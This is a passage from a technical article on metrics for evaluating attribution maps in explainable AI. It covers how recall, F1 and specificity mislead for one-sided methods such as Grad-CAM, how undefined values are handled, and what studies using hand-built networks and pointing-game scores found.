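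For a one-sided map, FN = TN = 0. Let P stand for the precision of positive relevance, TP / (TP + FP), which *Focus!* introduced as the Focus score. If TP and FP are both above zero, the other metrics follow directly:

| Metric | Formula | One-sided map |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 1 |
| False-negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 0 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (TN + FP) | 1 |
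| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | P |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 2P / (1 + P) |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 0/0 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0/0 |

The negative predictive value, the counterpart of precision, is the share of negative relevance that lies on the other images. The Matthews coefficient uses all four cells of the confusion matrix and ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance level.

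Recall is constant, so of precision (P) and recall, only P still depends on the map. Accuracy equals P, and F1 rises whenever P rises, so F1 ranks one-sided methods in the same order as P on any given mosaic. Reporting recall, accuracy and F1 alongside precision for Grad-CAM therefore adds no independent measurement.

F1 makes the measurement look better. A precision of 0.5 becomes 0.67, and 0.6 becomes 0.75. Versions of F1 that give more weight to recall inflate the score further. With F2, a common choice when misses are serious, a precision of 0.6 becomes 0.88.

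A one-sided map is like a spam filter that flags every message. *M-ArtAgent* (2026), which presents an AI agent for discovering influences in art, reports the scores of a classifier that always answers yes on a benchmark where half the right answers are yes, including an F1 of 66.7%. The paper uses these scores as a floor and describes methods that cannot surpass them as "not genuinely discriminative". One-sided maps on a mosaic have the same F1 floor of 0.67, because half the area belongs to the target class and randomly scattered relevance would have a precision of about 0.5.

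### Undefined values

The two entries of 0/0 are easy to overlook because software often replaces them with a number. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on baselines for yes-or-no classifiers, includes predicting at least one negative among its conditions for the Matthews coefficient. In *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer show that when a classifier gives only one answer, their own code returns "not a number", while scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, returns 0.

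A Matthews coefficient of 0 normally means that a classifier is no better than chance. Code that follows this convention would give 0 to every one-sided map, even one with all its relevance on the cats. A reader comparing methods by this coefficient would conclude that Grad-CAM had failed, when the metric does not apply to it.

Replacing 0/0 with 0 can also favour one-sided maps. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023), in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, warn that when lower values are better, this convention can reward a classifier for producing undefined cases. For example, the false omission rate, FN / (TN + FN), is 0/0 for every one-sided map, so the convention would give all of them a perfect score. Pries and colleagues assign the worst possible value instead. This removes the incentive, as their proofs require, but in a comparison of attribution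 methods it would penalise one-sided maps even though they have no false negatives.

Some maps make even the constants in the table undefined:

- If a one-sided map has all its relevance on the other images, TP is 0. Precision is 0, but recall and the false-negative rate are 0/0. F1 is 0 by the formula in the table and undefined if computed from precision and recall.
- If all the relevance is on the target-class images, FP is 0 and precision is 1. Specificity, the false-positive rate and balanced accuracy are then 0/0.
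- If the map is zero everywhere, every metric in the table is 0/0, including precision.

All-zero maps occur, for example, when Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets every value to zero, and how a study handles them can change its results. Suppose a method has a precision of 0.75 on eight mosaics and returns all-zero maps for two more. Its average precision is 0.75 if the code skips those two, 0.60 if it counts them as 0, and 0.80 if it counts them as 1. Baygin and colleagues show that scikit-learn has an option to set undefined precision to 1, though this choice sounds perverse.

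The LRP positive rule produces an entirely negative map when the class score is negative, which may well happen for "tabby" in a mosaic that is half sports cars. Recall is then 0 and specificity is 1, the reverse of the usual values, and precision is undefined (0/0). Averaged over many mosaics, this method's recall would mostly reflect how often the class score was positive.

### A comparison that the one-sided method wins

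Suppose a one-sided method and a signed method explain the same mosaic, with each map scaled so that its absolute relevance sums to 100. The one-sided map has 60 units on the target-class images and 40 on the others. The signed map has TP = 40, FP = 12, FN = 25 and TN = 23. The last two columns show the signed map after rectifying it or taking magnitudes.

| Metric | One-sided method | Signed method | Signed map, rectified | Signed map, magnitudes |
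|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Specificity | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The signed method is clearly better at placing positive relevance, with a precision of 0.77 against 0.60 for the one-sided method, but it has lower recall and F1. It could not have had higher recall, because the one-sided method's recall is 1 whatever its map looks like. At a precision of 0.77, the signed method would need a recall above 0.73 to have the higher F1.

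Deleting the negative values from the signed map raises its F1 from 0.68 to 0.87 without changing the positive ones. Deletion can never lower F1, because FN appears only in the denominator of the formula. Taking absolute values also raises F1, to 0.79, even though it lowers precision by counting evidence against the class as support. Anyone who tunes an attribution method for recall or F1 therefore has a reason to remove its negative values.

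The signed method's low recall partly reflects a real weakness. It put 25 of its 48 units of negative relevance on the cats, slightly worse than chance. Rectifying hides this error, and the one-sided method could not have made it because it assigns no negative relevance. But the comparison shows only that recall tested the signs of one method and not the other.

Specificity and balanced accuracy are biased the other way. The one-sided method is stuck at 0 and 0.5, so any signed method with some correctly placed negative relevance beats it on specificity. Accuracy is less obviously unfair, but it too compares different things. If s is the share of a map's total relevance that is positive, then

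accuracy = s × precision + (1 − s) × negative predictive value

The signed method's accuracy is 0.52 × 0.77 + 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.63. Its poorly placed negative relevance lowers this value, while the one-sided method's accuracy depends only on positive relevance.

### Methods that are almost one-sided

A few negative values are enough to make all the metrics defined, but they don't make them informative. Let N be the total size of the negative relevance in a map. Neither FN nor TN can be larger than N, so

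recall ≥ TP / (TP + N)

specificity ≤ N / (N + FP)

In a map with TP = 60, FP = 35 and N = 5, recall is 60/65 = 0.92 even if all the negative relevance falls on the cats, where it should not be. If all of it falls correctly on the cars, recall is 1, a difference of 0.08, and specificity is still only 5/40 = 0.125. For the signed method in the table above, N is 48, and recall could be anywhere between 0.45 and 1.

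The balance between positive and negative relevance also changes the score that a useless map gets. Fresz and colleagues say that 0.5 corresponds to random guessing in their metrics. For recall and specificity, this is true only if a map has equal amounts of positive and negative relevance. If the relevance is scattered at random over a mosaic, half of each sign falls on the target-class images. Recall is then equal to s, specificity to 1 − s, and F1 to s / (s + 0.5):

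| Share of relevance that is positive | Precision and accuracy | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

None of these maps contains information about where the evidence is, yet their recall ranges from 0.5 to 1. A recall of 0.9 could come from a signed method that is nearly always right about the cats or one that rarely produces negative values.

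Rescaling can also accidentally remove the negative values from a signed method's maps. Fresz and colleagues divide each map by its largest absolute value, which keeps zero in place and leaves all their metrics unchanged. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 instead would make nearly every value positive, and recall would then be 1 for every method in the study.

### TextFocus and the choice of accuracy

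Accuracy's chance level stays at 0.5 for any balance of positive and negative relevance, provided that half the mosaic belongs to the target class. This makes TextFocus safer than recall or F1 for comparing text methods. Mariotti and colleagues checked the chance level by giving a network random weights. Integrated Gradients scored an average of 0.51 on this network and 0.91 on the trained one.

They then compared six methods on three versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, which other developers had trained to classify film-review excerpts, full reviews and tweets. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.918, 0.830 and 0.943 on the three tasks. LIME, which repeatedly deletes random words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions, averaged 0.902, 0.852 and 0.845. The plain gradient, gradient times activation, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP stayed around 0.5.

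All six methods in this study were signed, partly by design. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, so the gradient has many values per token. Researchers often combine these values with a norm, such as the square root of the sum of squares, which is never negative. Mariotti and colleagues took the mean instead to keep the sign. With the norm, the gradient's TextFocus score would have been its precision, a different quantity from the Integrated Gradients score it was compared with, and readers could not have detected this from the results.

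### What Fresz and colleagues measured

The fullest test of these metrics on images is the one by Fresz and colleagues. They used two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet50 and the smaller VGG11, and three sets of mosaics:

- Cars/Cats combines "tabby" and "sports car", which should be easy to tell apart. It has 100 mosaics for each class.
- Mountain Dogs combines the Bernese and the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, two breeds that look alike to most people. It also has 100 mosaics for each class.
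- The ImageNet set has ten mosaics for each of the 1,000 classes, 10,000 in total.

Fresz and colleagues did not retrain the networks for these classes. In the Cars/Cats mosaics, ResNet50's top prediction was one of the two classes in 27% of cases, the other in 17.5%, and neither in more than half. Each of the two classes was among its top five predictions about three quarters of the time. Fresz and colleagues took this as sufficient evidence that the network had learned the relevant features.

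Four of the eight attribution methods gave negative relevance: Integrated Gradients, LRP, SHAP and B-cos. SHAP approximates Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a total among contributors. Unlike the others, B-cos is a network design that forces the weights to align with the input during training, so the network produces its own attribution maps. Fresz and colleagues therefore had to use different model weights for B-cos, which makes its scores harder to compare with the rest.

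Fresz and colleagues graded the four one-sided methods (SmoothGrad, LIME, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++) on precision alone, which avoided the unfair comparison described above. LIME is in this group because Fresz and colleagues chose to use its output as a yes-or-no mask of relevant image regions. The linear model that LIME fits can have negative coefficients, and Mariotti and colleagues used them.

B-cos is nominally a signed method, but it can behave like one that assigns only positive relevance. On the ImageNet mosaics it did well on precision, recall, accuracy and F1, but its specificity was consistently close to 0 and its false-positive rate close to 1. Fresz and colleagues attribute this to how little negative relevance it produces. Precision ignores negative relevance, so the high precision still counts in the method's favor, but the high recall adds little because a map with so few negative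 values would have high recall anyway.

Integrated Gradients had roughly equal amounts of positive and negative relevance, and most of its scores were close to 0.5, as expected if its relevance were scattered almost at random. Its precision on Cars/Cats was somewhat above 0.5. The maps looked like noise that was stronger on the relevant tiles.

No method did well on every metric. The best mean specificity for ResNet50 on the ImageNet mosaics was below 0.6, so even methods that produce plenty of negative relevance were not good at placing it on the other images. The experiment does not show whether this is a flaw in the methods or whether the other images contain little evidence against the target class.

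For the ImageNet mosaics, Fresz and colleagues recommend LRP and SHAP, while noting clear weaknesses in both. On precision, however, LIME had the best mean for ResNet50, and Grad-CAM seemed best for VGG11, where LIME came only fifth. Precision was the only metric on which these one-sided methods could be compared, whereas the recommended methods had scores on more metrics.

### Why an uninformative metric can look reliable

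Fresz and colleagues also asked whether each metric ranks the attribution methods in the same order from one mosaic to the next. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every mosaic produces the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. These are the values for ResNet50:

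| Metric | Methods compared | Cars/Cats | Mountain Dogs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | All eight | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Precision | Four signed | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy | Four signed | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| F1 | Four signed | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Recall | Four signed | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | Four signed | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

Precision over all eight methods reached 0.88 on the easy classes. Rankings were less consistent for VGG11, with alphas of 0.56, 0.14 and 0.56 for the same comparison. Fresz and colleagues conclude that the metrics using negative relevance are more reliable overall than precision, and count this as a benefit of adding those metrics.

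The Mountain Dogs column suggests that recall's consistency does not come from measuring the quality of the maps. The methods had the fewest distinguishing features to find in these mosaics because the two breeds look so similar, and relevance was spread more evenly over all four tiles. Precision and accuracy therefore ranked the methods almost at random, yet recall ranked them nearly the same way on every mosaic, with an alpha of 0.98.

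Recall could easily rank methods consistently across mosaics if it mainly measured the balance of signs. When relevance is scattered at random, recall equals the positive share s, which is fairly stable for each method. B-cos would then rank above Integrated Gradients on nearly every mosaic because it produces fewer negative values. Specificity would give the reverse order just as consistently, and its alpha was 0.96. F1 depends on both s and precision, and its alpha fell in between. VGG11 shows a similar pattern on the same dataset, with alphas of 0.72 for recall and 0.67 for specificity, but only 0.15 for precision and 0.14 for accuracy.

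Fresz and colleagues found that the imbalance toward positive relevance was strongest on Mountain Dogs, and they warn that some of the metrics mislead when read alone. They also stress that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be valid. Recall for one-sided methods is the extreme case of a metric that is reliable but not valid. If the study had included SmoothGrad, LIME, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, all four would have tied for first place in recall on every mosaic where they put any relevance on the target class, and the rankings would have looked even more consistent.

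## Recall measured against what the model is known to use

On a mosaic, every one-sided map has a recall of 1 because the denominator comes from the map itself. Recall can instead use a fixed denominator, the features that the model is known to use. A false negative is then a used feature that the map leaves unmarked, and a one-sided map can have many.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, define recall this way for linear models. A feature counts as used if the absolute value of its weight exceeds one threshold, and as marked if the absolute value of its relevance reaches another. Recall is the share of used features that the map marks, and precision is the share of marked features that the model uses. In the four-feature model, f = 3a + b − 2c + 0d, with both thresholds at 0.5, the used features are a, b and c:

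| Map | Relevance of a, b, c, d | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 3, 1, −2, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Magnitude | 3, 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rectified | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Top feature only | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| All ones | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The rectified map loses a third of its recall because it leaves out c. The magnitude map loses nothing, since the definition ignores signs. If the list contained only a and b, the features that support the output, the rectified map would have full recall. So recall means little unless we know whether the list includes features that count against the output.

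The map of all ones has perfect recall although it contains no information about the model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove more generally that maximising recall puts no constraint on the features that the model ignores. They also wrongly state that any map with the highest possible precision has the highest possible recall. The map that marks only the top feature has a precision of 1, because its only mark is correct, but a recall of 0.33.

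A linear model's weights show which features it uses. There is no equivalent list for a deep network, and training one on carefully designed data does not guarantee that it uses the intended features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) therefore alters the data so that a model must use the target features to reach high accuracy. A more direct solution is to set the network's weights by hand.

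### A network that counts colours

Zhang and colleagues built a network that names the most common colour in an image. Each image has four patches in four different colours on a dark grey background, and about half the pixels in each patch, chosen at random, have the background colour instead. The network works in three steps:

1. It detects colours. For whole numbers, ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the test for "greater than N" from the test for "greater than N − 1" gives 1 only if x equals N. The network runs this check on a pixel's red, green and blue values, adds the three results and subtracts 2, so only an exact match on all three gives 1.
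2. It counts. Convolutional layers add up the matching pixels of each colour, and the totals are the logits.
3. It applies softmax to these totals.

The design makes clear which pixels matter. Each pixel of the winning colour adds 1 to the winner's total, while each pixel of another colour adds 1 to a rival's total and so lowers the winner's probability. Background pixels have no effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore give these pixels ground-truth values of +1, −1 and 0, respectively.

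Assigning −1 to every rival pixel is a simplification. Suppose the totals for three colours are 100, 98 and 60. After softmax, the second colour has a probability of about 12% and the third practically zero, so a pixel of the second colour lowers the winning colour's probability far more than a pixel of the third. A map that showed this correctly would leave the third colour nearly blank and so lose recall. This problem does not arise for positive relevance, because all pixels of the winning colour have the same effect.

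Attribution maps contain continuous values, so Zhang and colleagues use "soft" versions of precision and recall that need no threshold. With a for the relevance of a pixel, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and g for its ground-truth value:

precision = Σ|a·g| / Σ|a|

recall = Σ|a·g| / Σ|g|

The denominator of recall is now the number of relevant pixels. Suppose 100 pixels have the winning colour, and a one-sided map assigns a relevance of 1 to 80 of them, 0 to the other 20, and 0.5 to 120 irrelevant pixels. Its recall is 80/100 = 0.80, its precision is 80/(80 + 60) = 0.57, and its F1 is 0.67.

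Zhang and colleagues compute these scores separately for positive and negative relevance, then for both together, ignoring sign. A method passes their test if its F1 is at least 0.5. A method that fails cannot be trusted on every network, but passing is much weaker evidence, since the method may still fail on other networks and these hand-built ones only partly resemble trained ones.

### One-sided methods on supporting pixels

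Zhang and colleagues scored Grad-CAM, information-bottleneck attribution and extremal perturbation (which optimises a mask) on positive pixels alone. This choice strongly affects recall. If the winning colour makes up 35% of all coloured pixels, a map that marks exactly the pixels of that colour has a recall of 1 against the positive pixels but 0.35 against all relevant pixels.

All three methods had high recall and passed the test, but they differed more in precision. Information-bottleneck attribution was the most precise. Enlarging Grad-CAM's coarse map to the size of the image blurred relevance into neighbouring pixels. The masks from extremal perturbation also included pixels that did not support the winning colour.

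These methods probably passed because smoothing the ground truth made the test lenient. Zhang and colleagues smoothed it because the methods produce smooth maps by design. They also ranked eight methods by their F1 on positive pixels, apparently without smoothing. Information-bottleneck attribution came second and extremal perturbation fourth, but Grad-CAM came last, three places below DeepSHAP, which had failed the test on positive pixels. Grad-CAM would presumably have failed too if it had been tested against the exact pixels. That standard would be harsh for it, since half the pixels inside each patch belong to the background and no coarse map can avoid them.

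### Negative values that carry no information

DeepSHAP found the right pixels in the colour-counting network but often gave them the wrong sign, so a method shouldn't get credit merely for returning negative values.

As an extreme case, suppose 100 pixels support the winner and 100 count against it, and a method assigns each of the 200 a relevance of +1 or −1 by coin toss. If signs are ignored, precision and recall are both 1. If only positive relevance counts, the method selects about 50 of the 100 supporting pixels, for a recall of 0.5, and about 50 opposing pixels, for a precision of 0.5. Because the signs are random, taking absolute values would discard only noise, and the resulting map would show exactly which pixels matter.

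Negative values can also come from a poor baseline, and nobody knows the right baseline for an ordinary photograph. In the test images, the background has the colour value 20 in all three channels. Integrated Gradients passed with this colour as its baseline. It failed with black, which looks almost identical, because it then gave background pixels positive or negative relevance at random. The network is sensitive to the difference because Zhang and colleagues designed it to respond unpredictably to colours outside its data, as trained networks often do.

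### A network built from logic gates

The colour counter responds only to what is in the image. In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built a network whose decisions can also depend on something being absent. Its input is a 3 × 3 grid, and each cell may contain a small pattern, called a concept. One class requires a concept in the first cell, another requires it in exactly one of two cells, and another requires that four particular cells do not contain it.

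Each neuron after the pattern detectors computes a logical operation and clips its output to between 0 and 1:

| Operation | Weights | Constant added |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1, 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1, 1 | −1 |
| not A | −1 | 1 |

The "and" neuron gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if A and B are both 1, and 0 if only one of them is. Brandt and colleagues obtain the ground truth by tracing influence backwards through these operations. "And" and "not" pass their full influence to each input, while "or" divides it among the active inputs. At the pixels, they multiply the influence by the detector's weights and, for a concept that supports the class, also by the pixel values. If three neighbouring pixels in such a concept have values of ½, 1 and ½ and weights of 1, 0 and −1, their ground-truth values are ½, 0 and −½, so even a concept that supports the class can contain pixels that count against the class.

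Two scores compare a map with this ground truth. Completeness, which resembles recall, is 1 minus the average error over all pixels that influenced the output, with each error capped at 1. It is unrelated to the property of the same name, which requires relevance to add up to the change in output. (Sarpong and Commey note that some evaluations also use that property as a metric, and that methods designed to satisfy it pass trivially.) Compactness, which resembles precision, compares the credit for correctly marked pixels with the error on pixels that the map should not have marked. Brandt and colleagues compute both scores separately for positive and negative pixels, and average them into a score called correctness.

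If a map has no negative values, its compactness on negative pixels is 0/0, and Brandt and colleagues set it to 1. These are some of their results for negative pixels, including DeconvNet, an older relative of Guided Backpropagation:

| Method | Gives negative relevance? | Compactness | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Saliency | No | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
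| SmoothGrad | Yes | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM | No | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Yes | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| DeconvNet | Yes | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Integrated Gradients scores 1.00 on compactness because it places negative relevance almost perfectly. Saliency and Grad-CAM also score 1.00, but only because they assign no negative relevance. As a result, Grad-CAM ranks above Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet, even though their completeness scores show that they are far closer to the true values on the negative pixels.

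Zhang and colleagues chose the opposite convention, setting both precision and recall on negative pixels to 0 for methods without negative values. If Brandt and colleagues had set compactness to 0, Grad-CAM's correctness would have fallen from 0.59 to about 0.10 and saliency's from 0.64 to about 0.15, putting both at the bottom of the table. A recall of 0 is fair because such a map finds none of the negative pixels. But neither convention measures anything for precision, and the choice between them determines the ranking.

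Completeness gives credit for blank pixels. If the true value of a pixel is −0.6, a score of 0 has an error of 0.6 and still earns 0.4. Any positive relevance there increases the error, so no one-sided map can have higher completeness on negative pixels than a blank one. SquareGrad, a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, reached 0.37. A blank map would therefore have a completeness of at least 0.37. Since its compactness is 1, its correctness would be at least 0.68, higher than every method in the table except Integrated Gradients.

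For one-sided methods, completeness on negative pixels mainly measures how much positive relevance a map wrongly puts there. RISE had a completeness of only 0.02 because its scores are positive nearly everywhere. This measurement is useful, but it doesn't show whether a method can find evidence against the class.

### Perfect recall from marking everything

Brandt and colleagues also computed ordinary precision and recall, after turning both the maps and the ground truth into yes-or-no masks:

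| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Saliency | 0.72 | 0.49 |

RISE has the highest recall of these methods, and Grad-CAM's recall matches that of Integrated Gradients. But RISE reaches perfect recall by marking practically the whole image, and only about 1% of what it marks is relevant. The denominator of recall is fixed here, unlike on a mosaic, but recall is still trivial because the map is so dense that it leaves nothing out.

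Brandt and colleagues remark that RISE's maps seem to be offset, but say they don't know why. This is probably because RISE gives positive scores even to pixels the model ignores, so those pixels count as marked when the map is converted to a binary mask. Subtracting the average probability over all masks before this conversion would make the test fairer.

Grad-CAM's precision was low because its maps highlighted every copy of a concept, including copies in cells that had no effect on the class. The last layers of the network do not use those copies, but Grad-CAM's map is a weighted sum of what the convolutional layers detected, so it cannot show which copies the later layers used.

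Reporting precision alongside recall shows which maps are dense, and F1 penalises them. In another experiment, on a network that counts white pixels, Zhang and colleagues included a map of all ones and a map of random values. The map of all ones has a recall of 1 by their formula, but these two maps ranked last out of eleven by F1.

### Thresholds and scaling

Recall also depends on which scores count as marking a pixel. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained three kinds of image network on computer-drawn cells from ten classes. For each image, they made a mask that assigned 0.9 to features that distinguish the classes, such as tails, 0.4 to the rest of the cell and 0 to the background. They sorted the scores of each attribution map into five bands: strongly positive, weakly positive, near zero, weakly negative and strongly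 negative. A relevant pixel whose score falls in the near-zero band counts as a false negative.

The limits of these bands affect the results, so Tjoa and Guan tried a range of them. At first, a pixel needed a score above 0.3 to count as weakly positive and above 0.5 to count as strongly positive. They lowered these limits in small steps to 0.025 and 0.225, and recorded the average and best scores for each image. Recall was generally low, mostly because the maps marked the edges of a cell and left its inside blank. Saliency on AlexNet had the highest recall because its maps had a broad halo of positive values around the relevant area. Deconvolution, the DeconvNet method, also had fairly high recall, partly because grid-like artefacts covered its maps, but its precision was low.

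These results are weaker evidence of omissions than those from hand-set networks. The masks show what Tjoa and Guan thought should matter, but the networks learned from data and may use other features. If a network recognises cells by their edges, a faithful map should leave the inside blank, and its low recall is due to an error in the mask.

The denominator of recall isn't entirely fixed in this study either. A relevant pixel in the wrong band counts as a false positive, even if it has negative relevance, and so isn't counted in recall. A map with a score of 0.9 everywhere would have no false negatives and a recall of 1, although it gets most of the cell wrong. Tjoa and Guan noticed that DeepLIFT often put negative values in the right places, and that taking absolute values would have raised its recall considerably. They doubt that these values represented evidence against the class. They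 also recommend that anyone who takes absolute values run an experiment to show what difference this makes.

Tjoa and Guan's own method averaged more than 0.8 on both precision and recall, while no other method's precision got much above 0.4. But they had trained their method to reproduce the masks. Its scores therefore show that a network can learn to produce the expected explanation, which measures plausibility and gives little evidence of what the network's classification depends on.

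Soft metrics avoid thresholds but are sensitive to scaling. Suppose a map gives 100 relevant pixels a relevance of 1 each and all other pixels 0, so its soft recall is 1. If one of the relevant pixels had a relevance of 10 instead, dividing by the maximum would reduce the other 99 to 0.1. Recall would fall to 0.11, while precision would stay at 1. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that outliers could cause problems for their scores too.

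Zhang and colleagues scale positive and negative values separately, so that the largest positive value becomes 1 and the most negative becomes −1. This prevents a large positive value from shrinking the negative values, but it makes a map whose lowest value is −0.01 look as strongly negative as one whose lowest value is −1. Negligible negative values could therefore have a large effect on the scores of a method that assigns almost only positive relevance.

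A ranking measure such as AUROC needs no threshold or scaling. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen used feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, with ties counting as half. A map of all ones therefore gets 0.5, the same as random guessing, instead of a perfect score.

### Evidence from absence

Some features are hard to mark because the model uses their absence from the input. Brandt and colleagues showed their network an image that belonged to a class because four cells lacked a concept, and no method fully explained the decision. For the class that requires a concept in exactly one of two cells, they argue that a map should mark both cells. Only DeconvNet, KernelSHAP and LIME did so, and only in part. DeconvNet marked the empty cell for the wrong reason, namely that a concept there could also have satisfied the "or" part of the rule.

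The "not" neuron shows why this happens. Its output is 1 − x, where x is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. When the concept is absent, the output is 1 and the gradient is −1, but the gradient multiplied by the input is −1 × 0 = 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 also gives 0, because the input equals the baseline. With a baseline of 1, the contribution is (−1) × (0 − 1) = +1, and the absence correctly appears as support. In this example, the baseline must contain the concept for its absence to show up. Brandt and colleagues make the related point that darkening the pixels, as Integrated Gradients does in their test, suits classes that require a concept but not classes that forbid one.

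*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained networks also rely on absences. They say a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. For example, a network may recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of spaniel features. A map for a photograph of a setter cannot highlight a spaniel's snout, because the photograph doesn't contain one.

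Their solution is to explain the score for "Irish setter" on photographs of other breeds. If a spaniel's snout lowers that score, it gets negative relevance. They call this non-target attribution and tested it on a small hand-built network that distinguishes rightward movement from movement in both directions. One of the network's outputs subtracts leftward from rightward movement. Non-target attribution revealed this subtraction, which the usual kind of attribution missed. Hesse and colleagues caution that maps can be noisy, so a patch of negative relevance does not prove that the network encodes an absence.

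One-sided maps cannot provide this evidence in their standard form. On the spaniel photograph, a rectified map would leave the snout blank, and a magnitude map would highlight it as though it supported "Irish setter". But missing negative values do not cause the original failure on the setter photograph, which signed methods share. If the ground truth includes absent concepts, as it does for Brandt and colleagues, the resulting loss of recall should not count against one-sided methods in particular.

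A recent test on a language model may show the same difficulty. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses 100 pairs of inputs that differ by a small edit to test whether attribution methods can identify the internal features that the edit changed. SHAP had an AUROC of 0.79 when the edit inserted something, but only 0.52, barely better than chance, when it removed something. The model's output moved in the expected direction for 77% of removals and 70% of insertions, so the gap is not due to removals being less reliable test cases. If SHAP explained the text after the edit, the removed features were no longer active, and SHAP had the same problem as a map that should show a setter's missing snout.

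## Metrics that ask where positive relevance falls

Several common metrics compare a map's positive relevance with a region where evidence for the target class should lie. They need no negative values, so maps with only positive relevance can score anywhere from 0 to 1. The same metrics can be used on signed maps once negative values are replaced with zero. To interpret a score, we also need the chance level, which is the score that randomly scattered relevance would get.

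### Four scores and their chance levels

The Focus score is the precision of positive relevance on a mosaic, TP / (TP + FP). *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* explains it as the probability that a pixel drawn at random, in proportion to its positive relevance, lies on an image of the target class. The chance level is 0.5 because target-class images always fill half the mosaic.

Arras and colleagues proposed two scores for images with a mask. Relevance mass accuracy, also known as the energy-based pointing game, has the same form as Focus:

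mass accuracy = relevance inside the mask / all relevance

Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the map's K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. It uses the relevance scores only to rank the pixels.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). It uses only the highest point of a map, which counts as a hit if it lies on an object of the target class. The version in *There and Back Again* (2020) makes one map for every class in a photograph, accepts points up to 15 pixels from the object, and averages the accuracy over the classes.

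| Metric | Formula | Chance level | Poor map that scores well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Positive relevance on target-class tiles / all positive relevance | 0.5 | One bright pixel on a target-class tile |
| Mass accuracy | Relevance in mask / all relevance | Mask area / image area | One bright pixel in the mask |
| Rank accuracy | Top K pixels in mask / K | Mask area / image area | 1.00 inside the mask, 0.99 everywhere else |
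| Pointing game | Hits / (hits + misses) | Area that counts as a hit / image area | A bright point at the centre of every image |

For the last three metrics, the chance level changes from image to image. A mass accuracy of 0.45 is barely above chance if the mask covers 40% of the image, while 0.30 is six times chance if the mask covers 5%. A simple correction is (score − m) / (1 − m), where m is the mask's share of the image. The corrected score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. In this example, 0.45 becomes 0.08 and 0.30 becomes 0.26.

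In the pointing game, the tolerance also raises the chance level. A 60 × 60 pixel object covers 7% of a 224 × 224 pixel image, but with a 15-pixel tolerance on every side, about 16% of the image counts as a hit.

The main object in ordinary photographs is often in the middle, so correcting for area is not enough. Arras and colleagues point out that always choosing the centre does well in the pointing game. A fixed blob at the centre is therefore a better baseline than random relevance. *There and Back Again* also reports results on a harder subset, in which the target objects cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

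Rank accuracy can be unreliable for one-sided maps that contain many zeros. Suppose a mask has 1,000 pixels and a rectified map has only 300 positive values, all inside it. The other 700 places in the top 1,000 go to pixels tied at zero, so the score can be anywhere from 0.3 to 1 depending on how the software breaks ties. A signed map has fewer ties because pixels with negative relevance rank below irrelevant ones.

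### Small objects and large ones

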